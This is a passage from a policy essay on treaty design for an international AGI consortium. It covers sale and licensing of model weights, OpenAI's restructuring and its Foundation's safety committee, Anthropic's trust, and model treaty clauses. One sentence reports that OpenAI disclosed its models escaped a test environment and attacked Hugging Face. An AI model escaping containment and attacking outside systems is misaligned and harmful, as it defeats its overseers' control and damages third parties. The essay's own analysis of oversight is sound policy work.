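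The harshest sanction would be to make the buyer return the assets after a serious breach. This is reasonable for chips, but returning weights achieves little if the buyer keeps a copy. Instead, the residual organization could hold an encrypted copy of each new model and let another company run it after a breach. Some software customers have similar contracts, which give them the source code if their supplier fails, but nobody has tried this with a frontier model.

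The members could also keep ownership and sell only limited rights. For example, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods were time-limited, and its 2025 agreement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware (Fortune, 2025). The consortium could license its models to several companies for a few years and for named uses. If it ran the models in its own data centres, it could end a licence by cutting off access, without having to recover any weights.

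### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is probably the closest precedent for giving private investors a larger role in an AI developer while trying to protect its public purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a business that the nonprofit controlled. Its first restructuring plan would have ended that control. OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

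Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion at the time. The Foundation also holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets or change its mission. The memorandum also requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. It lets a safety committee of the nonprofit halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

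California reserved a smaller role. It must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to weakening the Foundation's own rights, and it can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. The notice gives the state time to go to court but not a veto. The Foundation's power over directors and asset sales lasts only while it holds the Class N stock, which its board may give up.

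Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser to check the terms. If governments sold an AGI project, the people of non-member countries would have no such representative.

There is some evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and met no resistance. The dates are not public, so these delays may have come before the restructuring. In October 2025, the critic Weissman had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

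The same testimony appears in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The review found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The contract that gives the committee its approval rights is secret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reviewers could not tell whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs. *OpenAI Report Card*, also by critics, notes that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are not also on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September.

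The Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest, because it could lose billions of dollars if it halted an important model. Its assets were worth $167 billion by December 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and most of that is presumably OpenAI stock. But Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Class N stock would let the Foundation keep control even after selling its 26% stake. A residual organization for AGI could hold only the control share and be funded by a fixed fee, so that it would not lose money by stopping a release.

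### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's filing describes a different arrangement, in which the company would have five classes of common stock and sell only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share held for the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes.

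This would protect the company's mission from outside shareholders, who could not outvote the founders. It gives less protection against the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The founders' special share loses its power if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The trust would then have more influence, though shareholders could still amend the trust's powers.

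In an AGI consortium, the United States would be in the founders' position. A trust could keep private investors from taking over, but it would be a weak check on a government that could change the trust's rules. A government can also hold a special share indefinitely, whereas a founder's control ends with retirement or death.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three, despite their different structures, ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. If Kolter's account is right, there have been small exceptions, but delaying a product costs much less than abandoning one. Anthropic's structure has not yet been tested with public shareholders. On present evidence, governments should not expect a mission statement and a sympathetic board to substitute for an outside regulator.

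### Should the members sell at all?

A sale could defeat the consortium's aim of keeping AGI out of any single country's control. Selling the newest model to one company would put it under the control of one board and, most likely, under American law. If the member governments kept the training limit in force for everyone else, they would be enforcing a private monopoly. Lifting the limit at the time of the sale would allow others to compete with the buyer, but it would also restart the AGI race.

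Regulation also depends on the government staying stronger than the company. The government stayed stronger than Intelsat, but it might not stay stronger than a company whose AI could do nearly all economic work, including lobbying, litigation and cyberattacks.

A permanent public monopoly could be worse. Forethought lists abuse of power and reduced innovation among the drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private development. The governments that owned the project would also regulate it. With no rival for comparison, outsiders would struggle to judge whether its prices were fair or its safety work was good. International organizations also often have legal immunity, which the Tin Council used to resist creditors. Someone harmed by a consortium's model might find no court willing to hear the case. Governments also have police and armies, so they could do more harm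 with AGI than a company could.

The case against selling the consortium's model seems stronger while it is well ahead of all others, because a sale would give that lead to one owner, than once several independent developers have models of similar ability. Until then, the members could keep the weights and license limited uses to many companies. But the members' own limit on training would keep rivals from catching up, so they would have to relax it gradually before any sale and check whether doing so was safe. If relaxing the limit was never safe, the monopoly would have to stay public, and the members would need to give courts and auditors real power over it.

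### Model clauses

The clauses below are a starting point for a treaty that permits both closure and sale.

| Clause | Failure it answers | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| When the members vote to close the project, or its cash falls below the set reserve, training stops and a named caretaker takes custody of the models. It may not run, train or release them. Destroying a model requires a separate vote. | The six-month gap in ownership of the European Coal and Steel Community's assets | The European Commission looked after the Community's money; untested for models |
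| Governments share debts in proportion to the equity they bought, up to a stated ceiling. They pay in a third of the ceiling and guarantee the rest. The consortium never pledges model weights. | The dispute over the Tin Council's debts | Development banks use capital guarantees; the ban on pledging weights is untested |
| An independent adviser values the project, and the contractor takes no part. Countries with reserved shares receive their part of the price, and an independent advocate represents them. | A buyer that knows more than the sellers, and beneficiaries with no voice | Delaware's review of OpenAI; untested between states |
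| For twenty years, the buyer pays the sellers a fixed share of gains from assets that the valuation left out. | The Signatories' sale of Intelsat before its spectrum became valuable | Intelsat's 2025 sale included a right lasting seven and a half years; a longer one is untested |
| The buyer needs the residual organization's approval to train each new large model, and each approval carries the public duties. | Duties tied to one subsidiary or to ageing assets | American licence conditions for Intelsat; untested with a treaty body |
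| The residual organization holds a special share with a veto over mergers, moves abroad and sales of weights. Only a two-thirds vote of the member states, with one vote each, can give it up. No single government may hold such a share. | France's separate veto at Eutelsat, and the OpenAI Foundation's freedom to give up its stock | Inmarsat's 1999 special share had a narrower veto; the limits on giving it up and on rival shares are untested |
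| The buyer pays the residual organization a fixed percentage of revenue, in advance. | Intelsat's cut to its supervisor's income | Inmarsat's supervisor charges providers by formula; a share of revenue is untested |
| After a serious breach, the buyer loses its approval to train and returns the project's chips. Another company may then run the latest model from escrow. | Supervisors with no remedy except slow arbitration | Software escrow; untested for frontier AI |

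Because the United States could at first amend the draft treaty on its own, these clauses would also need a rule requiring every founder's consent to any change.
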